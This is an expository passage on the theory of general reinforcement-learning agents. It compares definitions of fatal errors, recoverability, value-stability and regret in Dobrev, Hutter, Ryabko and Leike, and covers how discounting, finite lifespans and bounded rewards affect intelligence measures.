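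| 5 | 0.70 | 10.28 | −2.15 |

The fifth transition is fatal. The agent can't prevent it, because the humming keeps growing until the fuel is down to 0.5, and grows faster if the agent leaves the fuel higher. The turbine was already in a supercritical state when the reward was 3.58. Hans and colleagues say their simulation is difficult because many states that look safe from the current reward are already supercritical.

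Yet the agent hasn't made a fatal error by Dobrev's definitions. It can still reduce the fuel to zero, which stops the humming completely, and then run the simulated turbine as before, so its best long-run average hasn't changed. A real turbine might be ruined, but the simulation doesn't include lasting damage, so the threshold has to stand in for it. The east island is the reverse case, because a reward of 0.6 is never below the threshold, however much the agent has lost by going there.

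Hans and colleagues also ignore how likely a disaster is. If being stranded on the rock gave a reward below the threshold, taking the ferry would be a fatal error whether the risk of being stranded was 10% or one in a billion. This is reasonable if the agent is controlling an expensive turbine, but as a general definition it would rule out almost any useful action in a world with a little randomness.

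### Death and ignorance

The most obvious fatal error is dying. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which considers every computable world and gives more weight to simpler ones, can represent death without any addition to its design. Some of the programs it uses to predict its world stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities of its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall can represent the chance of death.

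Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. If the agent has history h and takes action a, this chance is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where ν(e | h, a) is the probability of receiving observation and reward e next. If there are two possible results with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the agent has a 10% chance of receiving nothing at all. It then can't act again, because its policy needs a new observation before it can pick the next action.

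Death could also be described as a state that the agent can't leave, in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that if this reward is 0, every policy has the same value as it does when death is described as missing probability. An agent that treats death as missing probability therefore behaves as though death gave a reward of 0 per step, even if nobody chose that number.

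So whether death is an error depends on how we write the rewards. If they run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death, and an agent that knows its world will avoid certain death whenever it can get any positive reward by staying alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, they run from −1 to 0. If every reward the agent can get by staying alive is then negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent will choose to die as soon as it can. With ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The east boat is still a fatal error after the change because it lowers the best attainable average from −0.2 to −0.4.

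Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has to mean death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may have nothing more to predict. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next, and explore a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

Their "perilous" world shows how much this choice matters. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the world has a 50% chance of terminating before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If termination means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3.

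Wyeth and Hutter point out that the cautious rule gives the risky policy a higher value than this, because the worst continuation in this world gives a reward of 1 per step, not 0. At step t, the agent has a 2⁻ᵗ chance of receiving 2, and the rule counts a reward of 1 otherwise, so the expected reward is 1 + 2⁻ᵗ. Multiplying by the weights and adding up all the steps gives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Always taking action 2 is now better than always taking action 1, although the probabilities are the same and the rule is supposed to be pessimistic.

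Dobrev's 2022 paper also covers the case where a model runs out of predictions. The model then predicts a special observation called "finish", which the agent will never see. Dobrev describes "finish" as a leap into the unknown, not the end of life. He wants his AI to avoid such leaps, so he gives "finish" a reward of −1, the same as any other bad observation.

This penalty is too small to do what he wants. Dobrev scores a life that ends in "finish" by its average reward up to and including that observation. Suppose an agent has received a reward of 1 in 800 of its first 999 steps and 0 in the others. If its model then predicts "finish", the life scores (800 − 1)/1,000 = 0.799. If the agent instead carried on forever in a familiar part of the world where it could average at most 0.5, its life would score at most 0.5, because the first 999 steps don't affect an endless average. Dobrev's best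 policy would therefore leave the familiar part of the world for the unknown, even though the model predicts "finish" there.

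## Which conditions guarantee that errors can be repaired?

When Dobrev tried to formalize his definition in 2005, he found that a world without fatal errors is "very difficult to define". He avoided the problem by describing a smaller set of worlds in which fatal errors obviously can't happen. Life in these worlds is an endless series of games, each lasting fewer than 1,000 steps. He uses the same series for scoring.

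The world has a final state for each result: victory, loss or draw. View returns a different observation for each, but World treats all three exactly like the starting state s₀:

World(s_victory, d) = World(s_loss, d) = World(s_draw, d) = World(s₀, d) for every action d.

So every game starts afresh. The tree of possible futures below a final state is the same as the tree below s₀, so the best attainable success is the same from both states. From the middle of a game, the agent will reach a final state within 1,000 steps whatever it does, and the result of one game doesn't affect an endless average. The best attainable success is therefore the same at every moment of every life, so no action can lower it. The time limit is essential, because without it the agent could blunder into a game that never ends.

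The construction also excludes many harmless worlds. Nothing carries over from one game to the next, so no opponent can learn from its defeats, and no project can take longer than 1,000 steps. Even Dobrev's tic-tac-toe world may not qualify, because the agent's eye may stay where it was when a new game begins. That game would then start from a different state than the first, although the agent can correct this in a few steps.

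Errors within a game can still be irreversible. A chess player who gives away her queen may be unable to save that game, but she starts the next one with a full set of pieces.

Dobrev gave up the independence of the games later in the same paper, when he shortened life to 100 games. There the world is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and the tape stores the world's state. To keep the games independent, he would have to wipe the tape after each one. He leaves it alone, partly because he thinks a real AI needs some connection between games. (Independent games are also easy to exploit if the world is deterministic, since a program that has won once can repeat the same moves forever.)

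### Ways back

Plaut and colleagues list periodic resets among the usual ways to make every error recoverable. Resets work much like Dobrev's games. If each episode lasts H steps and rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent's errors in an episode can reduce its total reward by at most H. But this works only if somebody can carry out the resets.

Without resets, the agent has to find its own way back. An MDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other in a finite expected number of steps. The town with two jobs and a ditch is communicating if it has no boats.

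The names for this property vary confusingly. Leike calls it "weakly communicating". Ryabko and Hutter call an MDP "ergodic" if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which is equivalent for a finite MDP. Leike's thesis uses "ergodic" for a much stronger condition, that the agent will get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows. The town is not ergodic in this stronger sense, because an agent can keep one job forever. Textbooks usually use "weakly communicating" for a slightly larger class than the communicating MDPs, which also allows states that the agent is certain to leave for good whatever it does, such as a training camp that closes after 50 steps. The rest of this section uses the textbook meaning.

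Dobrev's sequences of games belong to this class if the sets of actions and observations are finite. If we treat the history of the current game as the state, there are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other possible one by finishing the current game and playing again as often as necessary.

A weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states contains no fatal errors. If the agent can get from s to t and back, both states have the same best attainable average. States like the training camp don't change this, because the time the agent spends there doesn't affect the average.

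The *diameter* of an MDP measures how long it can take to get from one state to another. For each pair of states, we find the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. If the diameter is d and rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows the world loses at most d in expected reward by being in the wrong state, because it can travel to the right state and continue from there.

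The diameter also affects how quickly an agent can learn. Leike quotes a guarantee by Auer and colleagues that regret after t steps is at most of order

d · S · √(A · t),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. He also quotes a lower bound of order √(S · A · d · t), which no algorithm can beat in all such worlds. Suppose a world has ten states, four actions and a diameter of 100. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee is 2,000√t, which is more than t until the agent has lived for four million steps. The lower bound at that point is about 126,000, or 0.03 per step. So even when every error is repairable, an agent may need a very long life before the guarantee is worth anything.

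### Being unable to return is not always a problem

A world can fail to be weakly communicating and still contain no fatal errors. Suppose the agent starts on a pier and has to take a boat to one of two islands, neither of which it can ever leave. The best job on each island gives a reward of 0.8 per step. The islands are two separate closed regions, so the MDP isn't weakly communicating. But the best attainable average is 0.8 both before and after the trip, so neither choice of island is a fatal error.

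Ryabko and Hutter likewise call requiring the exact recovery of states "unnecessarily strong". The agent doesn't have to return to an earlier state if it can get back to high rewards.

For a finite deterministic world, we could therefore require only that the best attainable average is the same in every state the agent can reach. This also limits how much the agent loses while repairing an error. If there are S states, the best long-run plan is to walk to some loop of states and go around it forever. The walk takes fewer than S steps and the loop has at most S states, so an agent that knows the world never falls more than 2S behind the best average, wherever it starts. A similar argument works for finite worlds with chance, so in any finite world, banning fatal errors is enough to ensure that no repair takes too long.

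### When repairs take longer and longer

This is no longer true if the world has infinitely many states. The following example closely resembles one by Ryabko and Hutter but isn't itself from the literature. At each step the agent can work, which earns a reward of 1, or slip. If it slips at step t, it earns nothing for t steps, starting with step t, whatever it does. After that it can earn 1 per step again. A slip at step 1,000,000 therefore means a million steps without reward, compared with 10 for a slip at step 10.

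No slip is fatal, because the penalty always ends and the agent can then work forever, which gives a long-run average of 1. But suppose the agent slips at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on:

| Steps completed | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| 19 | 9 | 0.474 |
| 99 | 89 | 0.899 |
| 199 | 89 | 0.447 |
| 999 | 889 | 0.890 |
| 1,999 | 889 | 0.445 |
| 9,999 | 8,889 | 0.889 |
| 19,999 | 8,889 | 0.444 |

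The agent makes only six mistakes in its first million steps, but its average keeps swinging between about 8/9 and 4/9. Dobrev's midpoint rule gives this life a score of 2/3.

Slipping less often doesn't solve the problem. Before a slip at step t, the agent can have earned at most t − 1, so when the penalty ends its average is at most (t − 1)/(2t − 1), which is less than ½. If the agent slips infinitely often, its average therefore falls below ½ infinitely often, even if the slips are so rare that the average climbs back almost to 1 each time. An agent that slips more often does worse. If it works for exactly as long as each penalty lasted and then slips again, its average ends up swinging between ½ and ¼.

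Any finite number of losses does not matter in the end over an endless life, but a learner that keeps trying alternatives may never stop making mistakes. Such an agent must be able to repair each error, and the repairs must be short compared with the time it has already lived.

### Value-stability

Ryabko and Hutter turned this requirement into a definition in 2006. They compare an expert, who has acted optimally from the start, with a latecomer in the same world, who makes k moves, possibly all bad, before finding out what the world is like and how to act in it. A world is *value-stable* if the latecomer can catch up with the expert except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows.

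To state this exactly, we compare their total rewards over the n steps after step k. For every ε > 0 and every possible history of k steps, the latecomer must have a policy for which

P(expert's reward − latecomer's reward > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε).

The expert's rewards are fixed numbers, which we can think of as the expected rewards of an optimal policy. Their average must tend to the best attainable average. The term d(k, ε) allows for the reward lost during repair, and d(k, ε)/k must tend to 0 as k grows. The term nε allows the latecomer to fall slightly further behind the expert at every step. The function φ limits the probability that the latecomer falls behind by more than these two terms allow. Its sum over n = 1, 2, 3, ... must be finite, and the same φ must work for every history.

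The growing penalty violates this condition. If the latecomer slips just before it learns the truth, it loses about k, so d(k, ε) can't grow more slowly than k. If an agent lost only √t steps from a slip at step t, the world would be value-stable. After a slip at step 1,000,000, for example, it would lose 1,000 steps, only a thousandth of its life so far.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that finite communicating MDPs are value-stable. The latecomer travels to a state that the expert visits and then does what the expert does. The journey takes a finite expected number of steps that doesn't depend on k, and the chance of a much longer journey falls exponentially with its length. For worlds with hidden states, their proof also requires every possible reward to have some chance of occurring in every state, after every action. They also give a more general condition for worlds in which the influence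 of the past on future rewards fades quickly enough.

The two islands are also value-stable, since the latecomer can find the best job on either island within a few steps. So a world can be value-stable even if the agent can never return to where it was.

An example from Ryabko and Hutter, related to the growing penalty, shows how much the length of the return journey matters. We can picture it as a tower with infinitely many floors, where the agent can play a slot machine on its current floor, go up one floor or go down. Suppose the machine on the ground floor always pays 1 and all the others pay nothing. If going down takes the agent straight to the ground floor, the world is value-stable, because one move repairs any error. If going down takes the agent only one floor lower, an agent that has climbed k floors needs k steps to get back, so the world isn't value-stable. It is still communicating,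 because the agent can get from any floor to any other. The proof for communicating MDPs needs a finite number of states, because an infinite tower has no longest journey time.

The fast way down keeps errors repairable even when the machines have different odds and no floor is the best. Suppose the chance of winning rises towards 0.9 on higher floors without ever reaching it. The expert has to keep climbing, but it can climb slowly enough to be no higher than floor √t at step t. After any k moves, the latecomer can go straight down to the ground floor and climb about √k floors to join the expert. The repair therefore takes about √k steps, which becomes negligible compared with k as k grows.

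### What a learner can achieve

Unlike the latecomer, who learns the truth all at once, a real learner has to work it out from experience. Ryabko and Hutter prove that this is possible for any class of value-stable worlds that is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list. A single policy achieves the best attainable average in every world on the list. The learner has to know the list but not which world it is in.

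In the deterministic case, the policy works roughly like this:

1. It takes the first world on the list that fits everything it has seen and acts optimally for that world until its average reward is close to what that world promises.
2. It picks another world that promises a higher average and acts optimally for that one instead.
3. If the promised rewards don't arrive, it crosses the second world off and tries another. If they do arrive, it returns to the first world and tests both again, demanding a closer match each time.

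The two worlds have different averages, so they can't both keep passing the tests. The policy rules out wrong worlds until it reaches the true one. It may never run out of worlds with higher averages, so it never stops testing. But before each test, it works long enough that the loss from the test is small compared with the time it has already run. It can do this only because the loss from repairing an error grows more slowly than time.

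If the worlds involve chance, an unexpected observation doesn't prove a world wrong. The policy divides the probability of its whole history under that world by the history's probability under a weighted mixture of all the worlds on the list. It drops the world if this ratio falls below a threshold.

Ryabko and Hutter also show that we can't simply allow the reward lost while repairing an error to grow in proportion to time. They use a family of worlds with two actions, a and b. Action a gives a reward of 1 in every world. In world 0, b always gives 0. In any other world s, b gives 2 if the agent has chosen a at least s times and its longest unbroken run of b's is longer than the total number of a's so far. Otherwise, b gives 0.

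Suppose the agent has chosen action a 1,000 times. To find out whether it is in world 500, it has to choose b 1,001 times in a row. If it is really in world 0, it will earn nothing during that time, and its average will end up below ½. It also can't rule out world 5,000, because b wouldn't pay there yet. To succeed in every world numbered 1 or above, a policy would have to keep running such tests until b paid. In world 0, b never pays, so the policy would test forever and its average would fall below ½ infinitely often, although it could have earned 1 at every step. If the policy instead gave up testing at some point, it would miss the reward of 2 in some other world. So no policy achieves the best attainable average in every world of the family.

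This result is stronger than the one for the growing penalty. An agent in the world with slips could do perfectly by always working, and it does badly only if it keeps experimenting. In Ryabko and Hutter's family, an agent has to keep experimenting, and any policy that does so often enough to succeed in the other worlds fails in world 0. None of these worlds contains a fatal error.

### Recoverable but slow

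Ryabko and Hutter (2008) give a weaker condition in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. They call a world *recoverable* if, after any possible history, some policy achieves with probability 1 the same limit superior (upper level) of the average as the best policy from the start. The definition doesn't limit how long recovery takes, so the growing penalty and the tower with the slow way down are both recoverable.

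In return, the agent gets a weaker guarantee. For any countable class of recoverable worlds, there is a policy whose average comes as close as we like to the best possible level infinitely often, but the average can fall far below that level in between. In the world with slips, an agent could slip at steps 10, 100, 10,000 and so on, squaring the number each time. Its average would return almost to 1 before each slip and then drop to about ½. This agent meets the guarantee, but its score under Dobrev's midpoint rule is ¾.

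In a deterministic world, if the best attainable averages converge to limits that the agent can achieve, then recoverability and the absence of fatal errors are the same condition. If the averages keep swinging, a recoverable world can still contain fatal errors. Suppose there are two islands, and the first gives a reward of ⅔ at every step. The second gives rewards of 1 and 0 in the doubling blocks of Dobrev's swinging world, so the average there keeps moving between ⅓ and ⅔. The limit superior is ⅔ on both islands, so the world is recoverable. Under the midpoint rule, however, success on the second island is only ½, so going there is a fatal error.

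### Leike's condition

Ryabko and Hutter judge an agent by its long-run average. A different version of recoverability, from Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, uses discounted rewards. Let γₜ be the weight of the reward at step t, and let Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … be the total weight of all rewards from step t onwards. Write V\*(hₜ) for the highest expected discounted reward the agent can still get after a history hₜ of t − 1 steps, divided by Γₜ so that it lies between 0 and 1. The world is recoverable if

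sup_π | E^{π\*}[V\*(hₜ)] − E^π[V\*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here π\* is the optimal policy and π is any other policy. "Sup" means that we choose π to make the difference as large as possible. The first term is the value of the agent's future at step t if it has acted optimally from the start. The second is the value of its future if it has followed π until step t and then switches to optimal behaviour. The condition requires the loss from having followed even the worst policy to shrink to zero as t grows.

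Whether a world meets this condition depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and colleagues measure this by the *effective horizon* Hₜ(ε), the number of steps after step t that contain all but a share ε of the remaining weight. With ordinary discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for a fixed γ, the effective horizon stays the same, so a 100-step detour takes up the same share of the remaining weight at step 1,000,000 as at step 100. With weights such as γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to √t, so a detour of fixed length takes up a smaller and smaller share.

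The town's 100-step ditch shows the difference. The table gives the drop in the value of the agent's future at the moment it falls in:

| Step at which the agent falls in | Loss with γ = 0.95 | Loss with γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| 10,000 | 0.795 | 0.314 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.795 | 0.039 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.795 | 0.004 |

With γ = 0.95, the town isn't recoverable in this sense, although the ditch does no lasting harm. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary discounting makes their condition very strong, because the world would have to allow faster and faster repairs. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite communicating world satisfies the condition, even when some of the state is hidden.

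### From recoverability to small regret

Leike and colleagues use this condition to prove that an agent's regret grows more slowly than time. Their theorem also requires the agent to be *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that the expected gap between V\*(hₜ) and the value of what the agent will do tends to 0. The weights must be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t.

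Asymptotic optimality by itself does not guarantee low regret. An agent in hell is asymptotically optimal, but its regret grows by 1 at every step. Recoverability prevents this by ensuring that, late in life, every situation the agent could be in is almost as good on average as the one an optimal agent would be in. Together, the two conditions mean that the agent's future is eventually almost as valuable as an optimal agent's.

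This is still a result about discounted rewards, and regret counts every step equally. To bridge the gap, let dₜ be the difference at step t between the expected reward of any competing policy and that of the agent. Suppose that from step t₀ onwards, the weighted average of all future differences is always below ε. Leike and colleagues prove that

d₁ + … + dₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · Hₘ(ε).

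When we divide by m and let m grow, the first term vanishes. The last term also vanishes because the horizon grows more slowly than m, which leaves only ε. Since we can make ε as small as we like, regret per step tends to 0.

The conditions on the weights rule out two problems. If some steps had a weight of 0, the agent would ignore what happened in them and could lose a great deal of reward. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, an agent could repeatedly spend a fixed share of the horizon exploring, and its regret could grow in proportion to time too.

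*Thompson sampling* is one agent that meets the requirements. It picks a world at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, acts optimally for that world for one effective horizon, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that it is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of worlds, so its regret grows more slowly than time in every recoverable world in the class.

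The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose a world has two actions, one giving reward 1 and the other 0, and an agent picks the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in its first million steps, so its regret is only 20. But with ordinary discounting, each mistake lowers the agent's future value at that step by at least 1 − γ, however late it comes. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal, even though its regret is very small.

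If a world isn't recoverable, even an agent that knows it perfectly can have large regret, because discounting makes the agent short-sighted. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 can earn either 0.8 per step forever, or 1 per step for 50 steps and nothing afterwards. The second option is worth 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92, compared with 0.8 for the first, so the agent takes it. After the first 50 steps, it earns 0.8 less per step than it could have for the rest of its life.

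### Which conditions imply which

Value-stability implies recoverability in Ryabko and Hutter's sense, but the growing penalty shows that the reverse is false. The relationship with Leike's condition is less tidy. The table below uses the weights e^(−√t)/√t for Leike's condition:

| World | Value-stable | Recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter | Recoverable, Leike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with a 100-step ditch | yes | yes | yes |
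| Two islands with equal best pay | yes | yes | yes |
| Slip at step t costs √t steps | yes | yes | no |
| Slip at step t costs t steps | no | yes | no |
| Tower with the slow way down | no | yes | no |
| Coin toss between heaven and hell | no | no | yes |

The growing penalty fails Leike's condition for every set of weights that the regret theorem allows. The effective horizon grows more slowly than t, so when an agent slips late enough, almost all the weight falls inside the penalty and the value of its future drops almost to 0. Whether the penalty of √t steps fails depends on the weights. With these weights the horizon also grows like √t, so a slip lowers the value of the agent's future by about 0.39, however late it comes. If the horizon grew faster than √t but more slowly than t, the loss would disappear.

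In the last world, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 1 forever or 0 forever, whatever it does. Ryabko and Hutter's conditions fail because no policy reaches a fixed best average with probability 1. They studied only values an agent can obtain with certainty, and suggest studying expected values as well. Leike's condition uses expected values, which are the same here for every policy, so it holds. If we separate errors from bad luck, Leike's answer seems better, since an agent can't make a mistake when its actions have no effect.

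Leike's condition also rules out fatal errors if the weights meet the theorem's requirements. Suppose a recoverable world contained a fatal error. An agent could commit it on purpose and act optimally for the discounted rewards from then on. The agent would be asymptotically optimal, so by the theorem its regret per step would tend to 0. But a fatal error lowers the best long-run average the agent can still reach, so its regret per step can't tend to 0.

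None of these conditions ensures that an agent can find out which world it is in. Suppose the agent predicts each digit in a fixed, endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and each correct guess gives a reward of 1. Every such world is value-stable, because an agent that learns the sequence late can still guess correctly from the next step onwards. But for any deterministic policy, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the agent's guess, so the agent is always wrong. Ryabko and Hutter use this example, in which there are too many possible sequences to put in a numbered list, to show why their theorem needs a countable class of worlds.

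A class can be learnable even if its worlds aren't value-stable. If we remove world 0 from Ryabko and Hutter's family, the agent knows that b will eventually give a reward of 2. It can then alternate between a's and ever longer runs of b's until it gets that reward, and choose b from then on.

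## Is an endless life in good worlds too easy a test?

Excluding fatal errors gives every agent as much time to learn as it needs, but it also lets an agent succeed by trying everything. Dobrev noticed this in 2005, as soon as he replaced his vague "good worlds" with endless series of independent games. Some very simple programs satisfied the new definition, and he called them "trivial decisions" (TD).

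TD1 plays at random until it first wins a game, then repeats the winning moves forever. This works because the worlds are deterministic and every game starts from the same state. But if TD1 can't win, it keeps playing at random, even if it could draw.

TD2 fixes this by trying every sequence of actions until one wins. If none wins, it repeats one that draws. If none draws either, every sequence loses. No agent has a higher long-run average in worlds of this kind, so TD2 does no worse than a human.

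It may take a while, however. With two actions and games of up to 1,000 steps, there can be as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try. In 2013 Dobrev suggested that a person takes about 24 steps per second, like the frames of a film, so a 1,000-step game would last about 42 seconds. Suppose the agent wins only if it gets a certain number of two-way choices right, and learns nothing from a loss except that it lost:

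| Choices that must be right | Games needed at worst | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 12 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.4 years |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1,400 years |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁹⁵ years |

TD2's long-run average is 1 in every row. Dobrev complained that a robot is useless if it needs a thousand years to learn to sweep the floor, but a robot like the one in the third row would pass his test.

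### Adding chance doesn't help

Dobrev found it suspicious that such a simple program could satisfy his definition. He first tried to fix this by allowing chance in the worlds, so that repeating the same moves would no longer guarantee the same result.

If the agent knows the probabilities, it can still calculate the best way to play. It works backwards from the possible results of the game, taking the highest value where it chooses and the probability-weighted average where the world responds. A chess program would instead assume the worst response. Dobrev points out that someone who did this in everyday life would walk straight to the bus stop, assuming a thief had taken their car.

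TD4 isn't given the probabilities, so it estimates them by counting what happens. It usually plays the best strategy according to its counts, but it experiments in a share ε of its games. Each experiment loses at most one victory, so once the counts are accurate, TD4's average is within ε of the best possible.

Dobrev calls ε the program's "courage". If TD4 experiments in one game in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, it gets closer to perfection but takes ten times as long to collect the same data. Over an endless life the delay doesn't matter, so the program with the smaller ε gets the higher score.

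We can remove the remaining gap by having the program experiment only in games 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It then never stops improving its counts, but it uses only 1,000 of its first million games for experiments, so its average tends to the best possible value.

TD4 may have an enormous amount to count. Even with only two actions and two observations during play, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps, and each further step multiplies that number by four. Dobrev concluded that TD2 and TD4 are in some sense "extremely stupid". He distinguished speed from intelligence, since a human takes about a year to learn to walk, much longer than most animals, but his endless average did not measure speed.

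### Comparing a program with someone who dies

A person would have trouble outscoring even worse programs than these, because people die. Suppose someone lives for 80 years, or about 60 billion steps at 24 steps per second, and receives a reward of 1 at every step until death and 0 afterward. Their average reward falls to 0.01 after six trillion steps and approaches 0 in the limit. If rewards are never negative, every program does at least as well in the limit.

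Dobrev says only that *almost* all programs would pass, and the exact answer depends on how we model the dead. He describes a "dead program" as one that makes the same move at every step. If we model a dead person this way, they could do very well in a world that rewards keeping still, and a program that keeps moving would do worse.

His immortal "abstract human being" removes this problem but does not rule out slow learners. TD2 gets the best possible average in its worlds, so no human can beat it, however long they live.

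### Two ways to spend the first 80 steps

To exclude slow learners, a score has to take account of when rewards arrive. *Universal Intelligence* has a useful example. One agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per step and sticks to it. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging only 0.2, and then gets 1 per step. The table gives each agent's average under different scores, with the weights scaled to add up to 1:

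| Score | Quick agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Endless average | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Life of 100 steps | 0.900 | 0.360 |
| Life of 1,000 steps | 0.900 | 0.936 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.213 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.938 |

The exploring agent does better if life lasts more than 640 steps or if γ is above about 0.9983. Which agent is better overall has no correct answer, because it depends on how much we care about the distant future. Judging by the average over an endless life is the extreme case, in which the first 80 steps, or even the first 80 billion, don't count.

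### A finite life

Dobrev's own solution in 2005 was to end life after 100 games of at most 1,000 steps each. (He gives the total as 10,000 steps, but it is 100,000.) At 24 steps per second, 100,000 steps take about 70 minutes, which a real person could complete without much difficulty.

TD2 now makes no progress in a difficult world. If it tries its sequences in binary counting order, 100 games of 1,000 steps let it change only the last seven actions of each game, so it has no time to find out whether it should have started differently.

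The drawback of a finite life is that an ordinary mistake can be as bad as a fatal one. Suppose a life lasts 100 games and a mistake takes 50 games to repair. An agent that makes the mistake in game 10 still has 40 good games left after the repair. An agent that makes it in game 60 never recovers, because its life ends first.

The best behaviour also depends on how much time is left. Suppose an agent can draw every game, which is worth ½, or try a new strategy that has a 10% chance of winning every time and otherwise always loses. If it tries the strategy once with n games left and goes back to drawing if it fails, its expected total is

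0.1n + 0.9 · (n − 1)/2 = 0.55n − 0.45,

compared with 0.5n if it never tries. Experimenting is worthwhile only if more than nine games remain. Dobrev noticed something similar in people. He suggests that the young take more risks than the old because they have more time left to benefit from experiments. But he also says that people take more risks in wartime, when they expect to live less long, so a shorter life doesn't always make people more cautious.

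He admitted in 2013 that it would be better to define AI without choosing a lifespan. He considered letting the lifespan grow and taking the limit of the results, but rejected this because the slow learners would again be among the cleverest programs.

A finite life also limits the number of steps but not how much an agent computes between them. In 2005 Dobrev described another program, TD5, which calculates the best strategy for all 100 games by brute force. It learns as fast as possible by his measure, but the universe would end before it made its first move. It would also have no strategy for a 101st game.

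This last problem is one reason Dobrev later returned to judging an agent over an endless life. In a paper written in 2022 and published in June 2025, Dobrev argues that an AI won't know when we will switch it off, so it should work steadily until the last moment.

### Does discounting favour the untrained?

Discounting keeps life endless, but Dobrev objected to the weight it gives to the part of life before the agent is trained. In 2018 Dobrev added that we judge people by what they achieve as adults, not by how often they wet the bed as babies. Dobrev had also objected in 2013 that the discount factor γ is a parameter, just like the lifespan it replaces.

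His objection to the parameter is correct, and Legg and Hutter (2006) raise it themselves in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They want a single test of intelligence, not one for each value of γ. *Universal Intelligence* adds that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Endless length also matters little in a discounted life because, as Dobrev points out, there is always a step after which the rest of the life has almost no effect on the score. The first 90 steps have 99% of the weight when γ = 0.95, and the first 46,000 do when γ = 0.9999.

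Dobrev's objection about training is only partly right. The first step has the same weight in his life of 100,000 steps as in an endless life discounted with γ = 0.99999. If training takes 10,000 steps, it has 10% of the weight in the finite life and 9.5% in the discounted one. The discounted figure is slightly lower because 37% of that life's weight falls after step 100,000, when the finite life is over.

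Still, discounting makes a late mistake count less than an early one. With this γ, a loss at step 100,000 counts only 37% as much as a loss at step 1, although it is better evidence of what the agent has learned. Dobrev said in 2018 that it would be better to give the future more weight than the past, but he gave every step before the end of life the same weight.

The objection is much stronger against discounting that gives the reward at step i a weight of 1/i², which Legg and Hutter considered as a way to avoid choosing a horizon. Hutter notes that the agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age. At step 1,000,000, about half of the remaining weight is in the next million steps. But if we add up the rewards from birth, the first step has 61% of the total weight and the first ten steps have 94%. The exploring agent in the table would score only 0.206.

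We could ignore the early steps and calculate the discounted value of the agent's future from some later step. But then we would have to choose the step, which is the same as choosing a training period. If we avoid the choice by letting that step go to infinity, the slow learners pass again.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a practical test, supports Dobrev here. It rejects ordinary discounting for long learning tasks because discounting gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has probably learned the most. Its test instead uses undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, much like Dobrev's finite life.

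### A bounded total

Legg and Hutter prefer to drop discounting and require that the total reward a world gives can never exceed 1. The score is then the expected total reward. There is no γ to choose, because each world's definition sets how its rewards depend on time.

Dobrev's objection that every error in such a world is fatal depends on his view that a repairable error should show up as a fall in success that the agent can later reverse. But rewards here are never negative, so the total can't fall. The only possible mistake is to miss a reward, which he took to be lost for good. He considered the bounded total the most serious mistake in the paper because he thought it made learning impossible.

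Some of the examples in *Universal Intelligence* work roughly this way. In one world, the agent can move up or down, and it receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in round k if its last action was different from the one before. It can never recover a missed reward, so an agent that takes ten rounds to discover the rule can receive at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, however well it plays afterwards. By Dobrev's definition, every missed reward is a fatal error because it lowers the best total the agent can still achieve.

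But the agent can still learn from these errors, because it receives no reward when it repeats an action and some reward when it changes. Once it understands this rule, it can earn every later reward. The first reward is as large as all the later ones together, so luck matters a great deal. An agent that has an even chance of getting the first reward and then understands the rule will earn three quarters of the available reward on average, while an agent that always acts at random will earn half. Dobrev claimed that luck would average out over many worlds and leave all programs equally intelligent, but the difference between these two agents doesn't come from luck.

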